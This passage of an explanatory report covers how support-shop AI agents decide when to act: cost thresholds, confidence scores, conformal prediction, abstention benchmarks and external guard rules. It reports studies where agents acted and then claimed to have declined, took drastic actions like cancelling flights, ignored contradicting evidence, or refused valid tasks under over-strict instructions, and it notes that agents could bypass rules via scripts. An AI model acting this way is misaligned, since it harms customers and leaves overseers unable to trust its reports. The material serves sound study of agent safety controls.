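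If the action fails, or if more information might still help, the system looks for a check that is worth its cost. A check is useful only if it could change what the agent does next. For example, looking up an order wastes money if the assistant would pay the refund whatever the lookup showed.

In the test environment ToolSandbox, two thirds of the proposed actions that AMV-Guard could evaluate were harmful. It stopped all the harmful ones, let all the safe ones run and spent 34% less on checks than a version that did not adapt its choice of checks to earlier results. Checking everything cost more and let harmful actions run in 24% of cases. But AMV-Guard can only check an action against the facts it has identified as relevant. Harm still occurred in 7% of all runs when the agent's mistakes in planning or understanding the request were included.

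The protection was also weaker in a second environment, AppWorld, to which Wang and colleagues transferred only the core of the system. It let through about 16% of the harmful actions there and blocked about 29% of the safe ones. A limit of 1% on H is reliable only if the estimate of H is accurate, and an estimate that works in one environment may fail in another.

### Who should apply the rule

A developer could state in the model's instructions how bad each kind of error would be and let the model decide whether to act. Yamin and colleagues tested this on six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They first asked for the probability of an event, then gave the same evidence along with how bad each kind of error would be. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same answer. The models also stated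 different probabilities once they had the information about errors.

Working through the calculation in writing cut the contradictions to between 5 and 8% for three of the larger models. In another test, the researchers replaced one or both of the costs with irrelevant details. Models that answered directly could tell whether anything was missing in only 11 to 43% of cases. Special training raised this to at least 85%.

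The robot models were no better. When Pathak and Krishna varied the penalty for asking a question from 1 to 10, several models asked every time, whatever the penalty. In Derner's more favourable results, giving the models the whole table of losses reduced the average loss on household instructions from 0.83 to 0.57, about half the improvement that CATWAY achieved. In unfamiliar settings, this prompt alone was enough for four of the six model configurations to do about as well as CATWAY, and three of those four used a reasoning step.

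All these models are small, and Yamin and colleagues describe the largest current models as imperfect but fairly coherent in such decisions. But the shop has little reason to rely on this. Comparing p with 0.971 takes one line of ordinary code in the executor, and the result doesn't change when someone rewords the prompt. The shop can also change the cost of a mistake without retraining or retesting the model. The model, or some other component, then only has to supply p.

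### Disputed costs and uneven cases

The formula is exact, but the dollar amounts entered into it usually aren't. Derner calls the losses in his table a stated preference rather than an estimate, and he did not ask robot operators what values they would have entered. Wang and colleagues warn that a loss function encodes whose losses count and how much. They recommend documenting and auditing it, because a wrong number shifts the threshold for acting without any warning.

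The deletion shows how large this effect can be, because the shop saves the $6 while the customer bears most of the risk. A shop that counts only its own staff time might put the loss at $50, which gives a threshold of 0.89. If the customer also loses the receipts for $900 worth of guarantee claims, the total loss rises to $950 and the threshold to 0.994.

Leaving out other people's interests can also make a threshold too high. If a customer who is owed a refund would gain $20 from getting it at once, the full benefit is $26 instead of $6, and the threshold for the refund falls from 0.971 to 0.885. Wang and colleagues note that a system which declines too often burdens users with legitimate requests. For society as a whole, a mistaken refund is mostly a transfer, since the customer gains the $200 that the shop loses. A shop can reasonably count the refund as a loss, but it is then choosing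 to count its own money and not the customer's.

Some losses have no obvious dollar value. The simulations used by Wang and colleagues leave out damage to reputation, later harm to people and effects that appear only after a delay. Including these in a figure such as $20,000 requires guesswork.

Even with agreed costs, a single threshold per tool can be wrong if the cases differ in more than p. Suppose the shop can recover half of its mistaken refunds at a cost of $20 each and loses the other half completely. The average loss is $110, which gives a threshold of 0.948, but the right threshold is 0.77 for recoverable refunds and 0.971 for unrecoverable ones. If the shop used 0.948 for both, it would pay unrecoverable refunds at p = 0.95, losing an average of $4.30 on each, and hold back recoverable ones at p = 0.85, which would have gained it an average of $2.10 each. It should set separate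 thresholds wherever it can tell the groups apart in advance.

### Rare disasters and fixed limits

At the deletion threshold, 10,000 deletions include about three mistakes. The correct deletions save the shop $60,000 in total and the mistakes cost it the same amount, so the shop breaks even on average. A small business that cannot survive a bad month could still fail at this threshold.

Mistakes may also happen all at once. If the withdrawn policy leads the assistant to delete 500 accounts over one weekend, the loss is $10 million. The expected-cost rule treats this the same as 500 unrelated mistakes over many years, because it only adds up the average cost of each action.

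For this reason, industries in which failures can kill limit how often the worst failures may happen. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also cite SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for industrial safety systems, which they say requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. The standard is more often quoted as allowing up to 1 in 10,000 for systems that work only on demand, so the figure is best taken as a rough order of magnitude. Rabanser and colleagues apply the same principle to AI agents by treating safety as a hard constraint.

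These rates are measured per flight hour, so they do not transfer directly to a shop's account deletions. But as in aviation, a fixed limit on errors over time requires each action to be more reliable as volume grows. A shop that deletes 1,000 accounts a year and accepts one wrong deletion in ten years needs p to be at least 0.9999. If it grows to 10,000 deletions a year, it needs 0.99999. The expected-cost threshold, by contrast, stays at 0.9997 however many accounts the shop deletes.

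Proving that a system meets such a limit is hard. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 in 10,000, the shop would have to see about 10,000 deletions without a mistake. By the same calculation, the aviation target would require three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, so aircraft makers cannot rely on test flights alone. They also have to analyse how an aircraft's parts can fail, and nobody can yet analyse a language model in that way.

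An agent can both apply limits and weigh expected losses. In *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the agent first removes every action that the user has not authorised or that exceeds a bound on severe risk. It then compares the value of the remaining options, including doing nothing. Permission comes from a record that changes only when someone verifiably gives or withdraws consent, so a 99.99% chance that a customer would agree to a deletion does not authorise it.

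A fixed limit still implies a price for harm. With a benefit of $6, a limit of one error in 100,000 makes sense as an expected-cost threshold only if a mistake costs about $600,000. The advantage of a limit is that the shop can state it openly, check it against a count of incidents and keep it when someone offers a lower estimate of the damage.

Expected cost is a good guide for tickets and refunds, because they are frequent enough to measure and the loss from a mistake is limited. For deletions, the shop has no reliable estimate of what a mistake would cost and too few cases to confirm how likely one is. At 1,000 requests a year, ruling out automatic deletion costs the shop at most $6,000, less than a third of the illustrative cost of one wrong deletion.

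## Estimating whether a particular action is right

To apply the refund threshold of 0.971, the shop needs the probability that each refund is right, but its sample of last month's refunds gives only an average of 95%. Suppose a score could pick out five-sevenths of the refunds, of which 99% are right, leaving a group of which 85% are right. The shop would gain an average of $3.94 from each refund in the better group and could send the others to an employee.

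Developers can compute a confidence score for an action from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in the tool call, the agreement among several attempts, the model's stated confidence, or the record of the whole run.

### Token probabilities

Suppose the assistant proposes the $200 refund for Daniel Weber's coffee machine in a call of 20 tokens. The model gives 17 of them, mostly brackets and field names, a probability of practically 1. It gives 0.98 to the name of the refund tool, 0.90 to the token that distinguishes this Daniel Weber from the other one, and 0.97 to the amount. Software can combine these numbers in several ways:

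| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Lowest probability | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average (geometric mean) | 20th root of the product | 0.99 |

The product is the probability that the model would write exactly this call if software drew every token at random from the model's probabilities. Researchers usually work with its negative logarithm,

uncertainty = −Σ log p(yᵢ | request, earlier tokens),

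where yᵢ is token i of the call. It is 0 when the model is certain and 0.16 in this example, and it ranks calls in the same order as the product. The average is misleading here because 19 fairly certain tokens hide the doubtful one, which decides who gets the money.

Even a product close to 1 only means that the model was unlikely to write anything else given its input. If it treats the withdrawn membership policy as current, it may assign a probability near 1 to every token in a refund that the shop doesn't owe.

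Constrained decoding can also distort the score because it rescales the probabilities, as it did with the ticket's priority. A developer should therefore compute the score from the original probabilities, which still show when the model gave a higher probability to a value the schema does not allow.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tried to remove uncertainty about formatting from the score. A model may give similar probabilities to single and double quotation marks, for example, although the call does the same thing either way. Their software keeps only the tokens that could make a call right or wrong, such as those for the tool's name, the arguments and their values. For one model, these were 54% of the tokens.

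### Agreement among repeated proposals

Software can also have the model propose the action ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and run none of the proposals. It then groups the calls that would have the same effect. If eight of the ten refund $200 to the same customer and two open a ticket, the agreement is 0.8. A related measure, semantic entropy, uses the share of proposals in each group:

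entropy = −Σ share · log(share).

This is 0 if all ten proposals agree and 0.50 in the example.

The result depends on which actions are grouped as the same. Comparing raw text separates two refund calls that list the same arguments in a different order. Software can avoid this by parsing the calls and comparing the tool and its arguments. Calls that create a ticket are harder to group because the model may word the same summary in ten ways, and each would count as a different action.

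Agreement can be measured without token probabilities, which is useful because providers of the leading commercial models tend not to disclose them. But it misses mistakes that recur across attempts, like those of the steady agent. If all ten attempts start from the withdrawn policy, they will probably agree on the refund.

### Asking the model

The simplest approach is to ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. A more elaborate approach is to show the model its own call and the ten alternatives, ask whether the call is true or false, and use the probability the model assigns to "true". A second model can judge the call instead.

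Either way, the number is text the model generated or the probability of such text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it matches how often the model is right. A developer has to test whether it does, using actions whose correct outcome is known.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if its numbers match observed frequencies. It discriminates well if it ranks right actions above wrong ones. These are separate properties, as two scores for the same ten refunds show, of which eight were right and two wrong:

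| | Score for the eight right refunds | Score for the two wrong refunds | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Timid score | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.0 |

The calibration error in the table is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester groups actions with similar scores and finds the gap between each group's average score and the fraction of its actions that were right. The tester then averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. For the timid score, this gives 0.8 · |0.60 − 1| + 0.2 · |0.50 − 0| = 0.42.

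Sun and colleagues tested their probe using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, this is the chance that a randomly chosen right action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing refunds, because it is the same for every refund. The timid score's poor calibration is easy to repair, because after checking enough refunds the shop would learn that 0.60 means "right" and 0.50 means "wrong". One common repair, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that turns raw scores into probabilities. Because the curve only rises, the actions stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change.

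Ye and colleagues therefore regard calibration as secondary for deciding which calls to decline. A shop that derives its threshold from costs still needs calibrated scores, because a threshold of 0.971 is meaningful only if the score is a probability. Correcting poor calibration requires many examples with high scores. To estimate an accuracy of about 96% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the shop has to check roughly 1,500 refunds with similar scores.

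### Results on function calls

Ye and colleagues tested these scores on eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark made up mostly of Python functions. Depending on the request, the model has one or several functions to choose from and needs to make one or more calls. The researchers left out calls that software could not parse, since these would never have run.

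On all four kinds of request combined, the average AUROCs over the eight models were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.76 |
| Product, counting only tokens that matter | 0.78 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.72 |
| Average token probability | 0.71 |
| Entropy of ten samples, grouped by exact text | 0.72 |
| Entropy of ten samples, grouped by tool and arguments | 0.74 |
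| Model's judgement of its own call | 0.68 |
| Length of the call | 0.61 |

The simplest score does about as well as any. Leaving out formatting tokens gained 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The product also beat the best sampling score on these tasks, but not significantly. Its lead grew and became significant when the researchers added requests that the available function could not fulfil. Sampling was also slower, taking three hours to generate the ten samples for all models and requests, compared with 40 minutes to generate one call for each.

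Checking whether samples agree works better for ordinary questions than for tool calls, because tool calls allow less variation in the output. The average token probability was 0.97 on the function calls, compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions. In one case, a model with 7 billion parameters had to look up the value of a sculpture and added a year that the function did not accept. Every sample contained the same error, but the token probabilities showed slight uncertainty about the added year.

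The scores that ranked calls best were not the best calibrated. The lowest token probability had about half the calibration error of the product of token probabilities (0.075 against 0.147). The product underestimated accuracy, and the average overestimated it. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the model's stated confidence in its own call. It was 75% at a confidence of about 0.2, fell to 63% at about 0.5, peaked near 90% at about 0.8 and then fell again. Platt scaling cannot correct this score because no rising curve fits it.

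### What declining the least certain calls achieves

A risk-coverage curve shows what a score is worth in practice. Coverage is the share of requests that the system handles itself, and risk is the error rate among them. The tester ranks the calls by confidence, removes the least certain ones step by step, and records the accuracy of the rest. Ye and colleagues did this with the version of the product that leaves out formatting tokens:

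| Kind of request | Accuracy of all calls | After declining the least certain 30% | Surest 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function, one call | just under 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Several functions, one call | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| One function, several calls | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| Several functions, several calls | 79% | 86% | 93% |

On the hardest requests, in the last row, the system would decline 30 of 100 calls, of which about 11 were wrong and 19 were right. This would reduce the number of wrong calls that run from 21 to about 10. The calls that run would then be 86% accurate, far below the 97.1% that the shop needs for automatic refunds. At that accuracy, the shop would lose an average of $22.84 on each automatic refund. Opening a ticket requires only 67% accuracy, so the assistant could open tickets automatically without declining any.

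Only the surest tenth of the easier requests exceeds the refund threshold, and even this group's average accuracy can hide refunds that lose money. Suppose a group of calls is 98% right overall, but half of them have a 99.5% chance of being right and the other half have a 96.5% chance. The shop gains an average of $4.97 per refund in the first half and loses $1.21 per refund in the second. It should stop paying automatically where the next refund's chance of being right drops to 97.1%, even if the average for all accepted refunds is still higher.

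These figures apply to small models and single-turn requests. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but its scores would not necessarily separate the remaining mistakes from correct calls any better. The benchmark is also easier than the shop's work in one way, because each request contains everything the model needs to know. A call counts as right if it matches a reference call. In the shop, a refund can match the request perfectly and still violate the current policy.

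### Confidence over a whole run

The assistant makes the refund call after searching for a policy and looking up a customer. The probabilities of the call's tokens are conditional on the results of both steps. If the lookup returned the wrong Daniel Weber, the model may still assign a probability close to 1 to the customer number it copies.

To estimate confidence in a whole run, a developer could multiply the confidence of all the steps or use the lowest. Multiplying lowers the estimate for long runs, even those in which the agent corrected its mistakes, and neither method catches a mistake in a step that the model gave full confidence. A model can instead produce a confidence estimate from the whole run, but the tools it uses affect that estimate too.

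Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured this effect on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The model answered general-knowledge questions with and without web search and solved mathematics problems with and without running code. For each set of problems, the researchers took those that the model got wrong in every setting and averaged its stated confidence:

| Problems | Tool | No tool | Tool added by prompt | After training with the tool |
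|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Running code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Running code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the tools' feedback. A crash or an impossible number in a program's output is evidence against an answer, whereas a search nearly always returns some text that seems to support one.

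The explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because the two tools were used on different kinds of problems. When the researchers gave the model the code tool only through a prompt, accuracy on MATH-500 also fell from 63.4% to 48.6%, so some of the drop in confidence may have come from trouble using the tool. Even after training with code, the model's confidence in its wrong answers was close to 0.9. The comparison also used only one small model.

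For the shop, the search result is more worrying. An assistant that finds the withdrawn policy has a document that supports its refund, so the shop still needs to check whether the policy is in force, even when the assistant states high confidence.

### Training an agent to state its confidence

Xuan and colleagues also developed a method for calibrating whole runs, Calibration Agentic RL. The agent searches as often as it likes, then gives its answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Training by trial and error rewards it for both. In the version that worked best, the reward for getting the answer right or wrong is:

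right: 1 + β₁ · (1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong: −β₂ · q².

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how much the confidence affects the reward. A right answer receives at least 1, even with a confidence of 0, and a wrong answer receives at most 0. An earlier reward subtracted the full squared error of the confidence, so right and wrong answers both received 0 when the confidence was 0. The agent could therefore avoid a penalty by giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0.

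If the agent is right with probability p, it maximises its expected reward by stating

q = pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂).

The best confidence for the agent to state equals p, its probability of being right, only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. If the penalty constant β₂ is twice β₁, an agent that is right 80% of the time does best by stating 67%. A developer who penalizes mistakes more heavily during training therefore gets a number lower than the agent's probability of being right, and has to convert it before comparing it with a threshold.

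The method reduced the expected calibration error by up to 68% in models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, with little or no loss of accuracy. AUROC rose by up to 17%, so the agents had also become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Agents trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia kept much of the improvement when they searched the live web.

All these agents answered questions. To use the method for refunds, the shop would need access to the model's parameters and thousands of runs for which it knew whether the refund was owed. It would also have to get the confidence estimate before the executor runs the call.

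A shop that rents its model can leave the model unchanged and train a separate predictor on records of past runs, an approach that Xuan and colleagues mention but do not develop. Employees would mark which proposed refunds were right, and the predictor would learn from signs such as failed lookups, repeated searches or a low token probability. It could also use facts from outside the run, such as the policy document's date, even when the model's output shows no doubt about them.

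### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

Conformal prediction does not need a calibrated score. It produces a set of possible actions, rather than a probability for one action, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models that control robots. For example, someone might tell a robot running the paper's system, KnowNo, to put the bowl in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. If more than one action remains in the set, the robot asks a person.

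The shop could do the same with its support requests:

1. For each request, the model lists a few possible actions, such as stopping the renewal, refunding $200 or deleting the account, together with the option "none of these". It then gives each a probability.
2. Employees choose the right option for 200 past requests. For each one, software records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A large value means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
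3. The shop chooses an error rate ε, say 5%, and software sorts the 200 values from smallest to largest. It takes the value at position (200 + 1) · (1 − 0.05), rounded up, which is the 191st. Suppose this value is 0.88.
4. For a new request, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12.

If the model gives stopping the renewal a score of 0.90 and every other option less than 0.12, only that action remains and the assistant carries it out. If stopping the renewal scores 0.70 and the refund 0.20, both remain, and an employee chooses between them.

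The guarantee works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 200 old ones, its value is equally likely to have any rank among all 201. The chance that it is among the 191 smallest is therefore at least 191/201, or 95.02%, and whenever it is, the set contains the right option. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the system asks more often.

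The 95% is an average over all requests, including those that an employee decides, and over the possible samples of 200 examples the shop could have collected. It does not limit the error rate among the requests that the assistant handles alone. Of 1,000 requests, the sets may miss the right option in 50. If the assistant acts alone on 400 and all 50 misses are among these, it is wrong 12.5% of the time and the guarantee still holds. The refund threshold applies to those 400 requests, so the shop has to measure their error rate separately.

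Very small error rates also require many examples. For an ε of 0.03%, which corresponds to the deletion threshold, the shop would need more than 3,300 labelled requests. With fewer, the method always has to keep every option, so the assistant never acts alone.

The guarantee no longer holds when new requests differ from the labelled ones. Suppose 90% of the shop's labelled requests were routine and 10% concerned memberships. The right option was missing from 2% of the sets for routine requests and 32% of the sets for membership requests, or 5% overall. If the shop then raises its membership fee and 40% of new requests are about memberships, the overall rate rises to 14%, although the assistant handles each kind of request exactly as before.

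A new policy can do more damage, because the right answer to the same message changes while the model's probabilities may not. A different model, a new tool or customers who have learned which wording produces a refund can also invalidate the guarantee without warning. The shop therefore has to keep labelling a sample of new requests and recomputing the cut-off, but it has the fewest examples just after a change.

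KnowNo can also handle tasks with several steps. It scores a whole sequence by its least certain step and calibrates on complete sequences, so the guarantee covers the whole task. But the labelled tasks must resemble the new ones from beginning to end.

### Recognising when not to act

Software can use a confidence score to decide whether to stop an action. An agent can also stop by itself if it notices that an instruction is ambiguous or that two records contradict each other. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments.

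Each pair contains one task the agent should carry out and one it should not, and the two differ by a single change. In one example, the user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a privacy policy. In the altered version, the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists the approved version as 2025. An agent passes the pair only if it writes the briefing in the normal case and reports the contradiction in the altered one. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random passes at most a quarter of the pairs.

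About half of the tasks ask for a report, and the rest require a change such as sending an email or deleting a file. In tasks that require a change, software checks whether the agent made the critical call. In every task, GPT-5.4 judges from the final message whether the agent declined, asked a question or pointed out the problem.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Both tasks of a pair right |
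|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 17 models that did better at abstaining than at acting. It practically tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the best result, but in a shop, Gemini would wrongly carry out more requests and Opus would wrongly turn more away.

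Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, getting an average of 67% of pairs right, and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, getting 28% right. The shop's assistant would face conflicting evidence if the search returned both the old and the current membership policy.

The agents declined about as often on tasks that changed something (63.0% of responses) as on tasks that only required a report (62.0%). Wrongly deleting a file usually does more harm than summarising it badly, so they should have required more certainty before deleting.

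### Agents that see the problem and continue

In three of the eight categories, the agent can discover the problem only from a tool's result during the run. Liu and colleagues located where the problem appeared in each record. In 74% of the failures, the result that revealed it was already in the agent's context, but the agent went on. In another 23%, the agent never made the lookup that would have revealed it. In the remaining 3%, the agent acted too early.

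The researchers conclude that most of these failures reflect a lack of compliance rather than a lack of awareness. That slightly overstates the case, since a line in a tool's result may be in the context without affecting what the model writes next. But some agents mentioned the problem and then carried on. GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the document's contents. So even if the shop's search also returns the current policy, the assistant may not follow it.

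Across all tasks that called for abstention, the agents stopped and gave a reason in 59.9% of runs. They stopped without explanation in 17.8% and did not stop in 19.7%. In the other 2.6%, an agent carried out the action and then wrote that it had declined. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the tasks where an action could change something. An employee who reads only the final message might think, for example, that a refund had not been issued when it had.

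Some of the actions were drastic. Seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three models requested a transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

### Objections and newer models

Liu and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent stops silently, because the user learns nothing from it. This is the most debatable choice in their scoring. If a silent stop counted as a success, the best model would pass 74.7% of the pairs. That higher figure is more relevant to a shop worried mainly about wrong payments, since a silent stop leaves a customer waiting but doesn't cause a wrong payment.

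The scores also depend on the harness, the code around the model. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 64.1% with a different harness and a different hosting company, so the best result in the main test, 59.5%, is not an upper limit on what these models can do. Each model attempted each task once, which leaves a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way. Across three runs, GPT-5.5's result changed on 16% of the tasks that called for abstention.

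The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested. This probably matters little, because it agreed with the majority of human raters on 97% of the responses they checked, and two judges from other companies produced similar scores. The mix of tasks is a larger problem for anyone who wants to use the test to predict failures in a shop. Half of the tasks call for abstention, while most of the shop's customers may have valid requests. In that case, the shop could easily wrongly refuse more customers than it wrongly serves.

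Later models may do better than the newest ones in the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the trend so far gives no assurance of it. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 87.4% on tasks that called for action but fell from 69.8% to 61.1% on those that called for abstention. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, abstained correctly far more often than Gemini 3 Flash and acted correctly almost as often. A given model was also no more likely to abstain correctly on the altered version of a task if it had succeeded at the original. Developers who switch to a more capable model therefore need to test again whether it abstains when it should.

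A stricter instruction is the cheapest remedy. Liu and colleagues told three models to check every request for ambiguity and contradictions and never to proceed if a check failed:

| Model | Should act: before and after | Should abstain: before and after | Both right: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7%, 84.7% | 44.0%, 75.1% | 40.1%, 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9%, 87.6% | 43.0%, 67.0% | 36.9%, 58.2% |
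| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1%, 56.4% | 79.0%, 92.9% | 59.1%, 51.2% |

(The starting values differ by a few tenths of a point from the main results because this analysis counts slightly different sets of valid runs.)

The two models that had acted too readily improved a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the instruction made it hold back so often that it failed more than four in ten of the tasks it should have carried out. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing the eight kinds of problem in the test, so a shop's own wording may help less. Before adopting an instruction, the shop should test it on valid requests as well as on those the assistant ought to refuse.

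## Checks, permissions and undo outside the model

A model that mistakes the withdrawn membership policy for the current one can propose the $200 refund with confidence close to 1. To stop that refund, the shop needs checks that use information other than the model's output. It can also limit what the assistant's credentials allow and make errors easier to reverse.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines which controls could have caught the errors in 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven of them. An independent judge reading the ignored evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, and checking beliefs against the environment could have caught it in 43%. A language model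 made these assessments, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Almost none of the runs changed anything outside the test environment, so they provide little evidence about actions such as refunds, but they suggest that the information needed to stop an action is often already available.

### Is the policy in force?

The harness can require every refund call to cite the policy passage it relies on. Software then looks up the passage in a register of when each policy took effect and ended. The executor refuses the member's refund because the policy behind it ended two years ago. For some purchases, the policy that applies is the one in force on the day of the order, so the lookup needs both the order date and today's date.

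Each lookup takes almost no compute, but an employee has to enter the end date whenever a policy changes. If they forget, the withdrawn policy passes the check.

The lookup also can't show whether a current policy supports the action. The assistant might cite the 14-day rule correctly and still refund a member who is five months into her year. To catch this, the shop can turn the policy into fixed rules or have a second model check the refund against it.

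### Fixed rules

Fixed rules compare the call with the shop's records:

| Rule | Records it uses | Mistake it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The order exists and belongs to the customer who is logged in | Orders, login | A refund on someone else's order |
| The warehouse has registered the returned item | Warehouse scans | A refund to the Daniel Weber who kept his coffee machine |
| This refund plus earlier ones does not exceed the payment | Payments | A second refund for the same purchase |
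| A member cancelled within 14 days and has used no benefits | Memberships | The refund based on the withdrawn policy |

The last rule works whichever policy the model has read.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote rules of this kind in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their software lets a call run only if

allow = (at least one permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no rule has failed with an error).

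Without the last condition, a rule such as "not already refunded" might pass because the payment record did not load. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. The proof doesn't show that the rules are right or that the records are accurate.

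They tested the system on τ²-bench with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without the rules, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. With the rules, the software stopped 1,702 calls and no forbidden call ran. The stopped calls included 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed and 268 actions on records that belonged to someone else.

Refusing an agent's calls without explanation lowered task success from 72.7% to 68.9%. When the software also told the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply, success was 70.9%, not significantly below 72.7%. In a later analysis, a search program looked for small corrections to 252 calls that the software had refused because of a wrong value, and found a permitted version of 88. In 64 of these, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections,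 so their effect on success is unknown.

A model acting as judge reported violations in 9.7% of conversations without rules and still reported them in 6.5% with rules and feedback. Some of the reports in this second group were mistakes by the judge. Others involved requirements that the rules left out, or cases in which the software had wrongly recorded that a customer had agreed.

### Turning a written policy into rules

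Writing rules takes work. The three policies in LeanGuard required 45 rules in 583 lines of code, which a model drafted and people corrected by hand. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates more of this work. A model extracts candidate rules from the policy text, and ordinary software then checks whether each rule can work with the available tools.

Many of the candidate rules had structural faults. The model turned the instruction to authenticate a customer before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. Another rule required the customer's approval for eight tools that only read data. The software repaired or rejected 37% of the candidates for an airline and 13% of those for a shop because of faults like these. A larger model also wrote faulty rules.

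The resulting rules reduced the share of the airline agent's calls that broke the policy, among those that changed something, from 66.3% to 2.6%. In the shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline figures depend on how strictly one reads the requirement for confirmation. If a customer may approve several changes at once, the rate without the rules is 36.8%. All three researchers work at the company where they developed NOMOS, so an independent test would be valuable.

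A rule can also work as written and still block legitimate calls. One rule in an early version refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in conversations that had ended correctly without it. Yu, Kim and Choi found this problem by replaying the rules over recorded conversations, without running the agent again. The support shop could test its own rules the same way on last month's correct refunds.

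A check depends on the source of its facts as much as on its rule. In *VeriGuard* (2025), software verifies the code of each rule, but a language model fills in the values that the code checks. If the model wrongly records that the coffee machine has arrived, a correct rule will approve the refund while the customer still has the machine. LeanGuard avoids this by reading its facts from the database.

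An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to bypass the executor's rules by running a script. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore enforces rules in the operating system, where it can also monitor programs that the agent's commands start. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it.

### Dry runs

A dry run works out what an action would change without making the change permanent. For a refund in the shop's own database, software can start a transaction, apply the refund, compare the records before and after, and then cancel the transaction. For example, one payment might go from $0 to $200 refunded and one membership from paid to repaid. The executor checks these changes against those the shop expects for a refund and stops if anything else would change.

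This catches effects that a tool's description leaves out. The delete tool that removes every account registered to the same email address would show two deleted accounts instead of the expected one, so the executor could refuse. None of the fixed rules in the table would have caught the extra deletion, since the customer number was correct.

A dry run doesn't show whether the change is justified. For example, the refund under the withdrawn policy produces the same change that the shop expects from any refund. The preview may also leave out later effects, such as the nightly job that switches off a refunded membership. Another employee may also change the record between the preview and the real action.

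*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recommended that more services offer dry runs, as some cloud platforms already do. If the payment provider offers none, the shop has to build a simulation of the provider and keep it accurate. An easier option is to check a proposed action only against the current state, as the tested version of *POLAR* (2026) does. It does not simulate the complete state after the action, so it would miss the second account.

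### A second model

A second model can check things the shop has no rule for, such as whether a customer is really asking for a refund, but it can also be wrong. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange toy blocks and then checked its own plans. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones. A conventional program that used the rules of the task checked the same plans reliably.

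GPT-4 is old, and current models probably judge such plans far better. But the two error rates show what a shop needs to measure. If a checker misses a share m of wrong refunds and blocks a share f of right ones, it is worth at most

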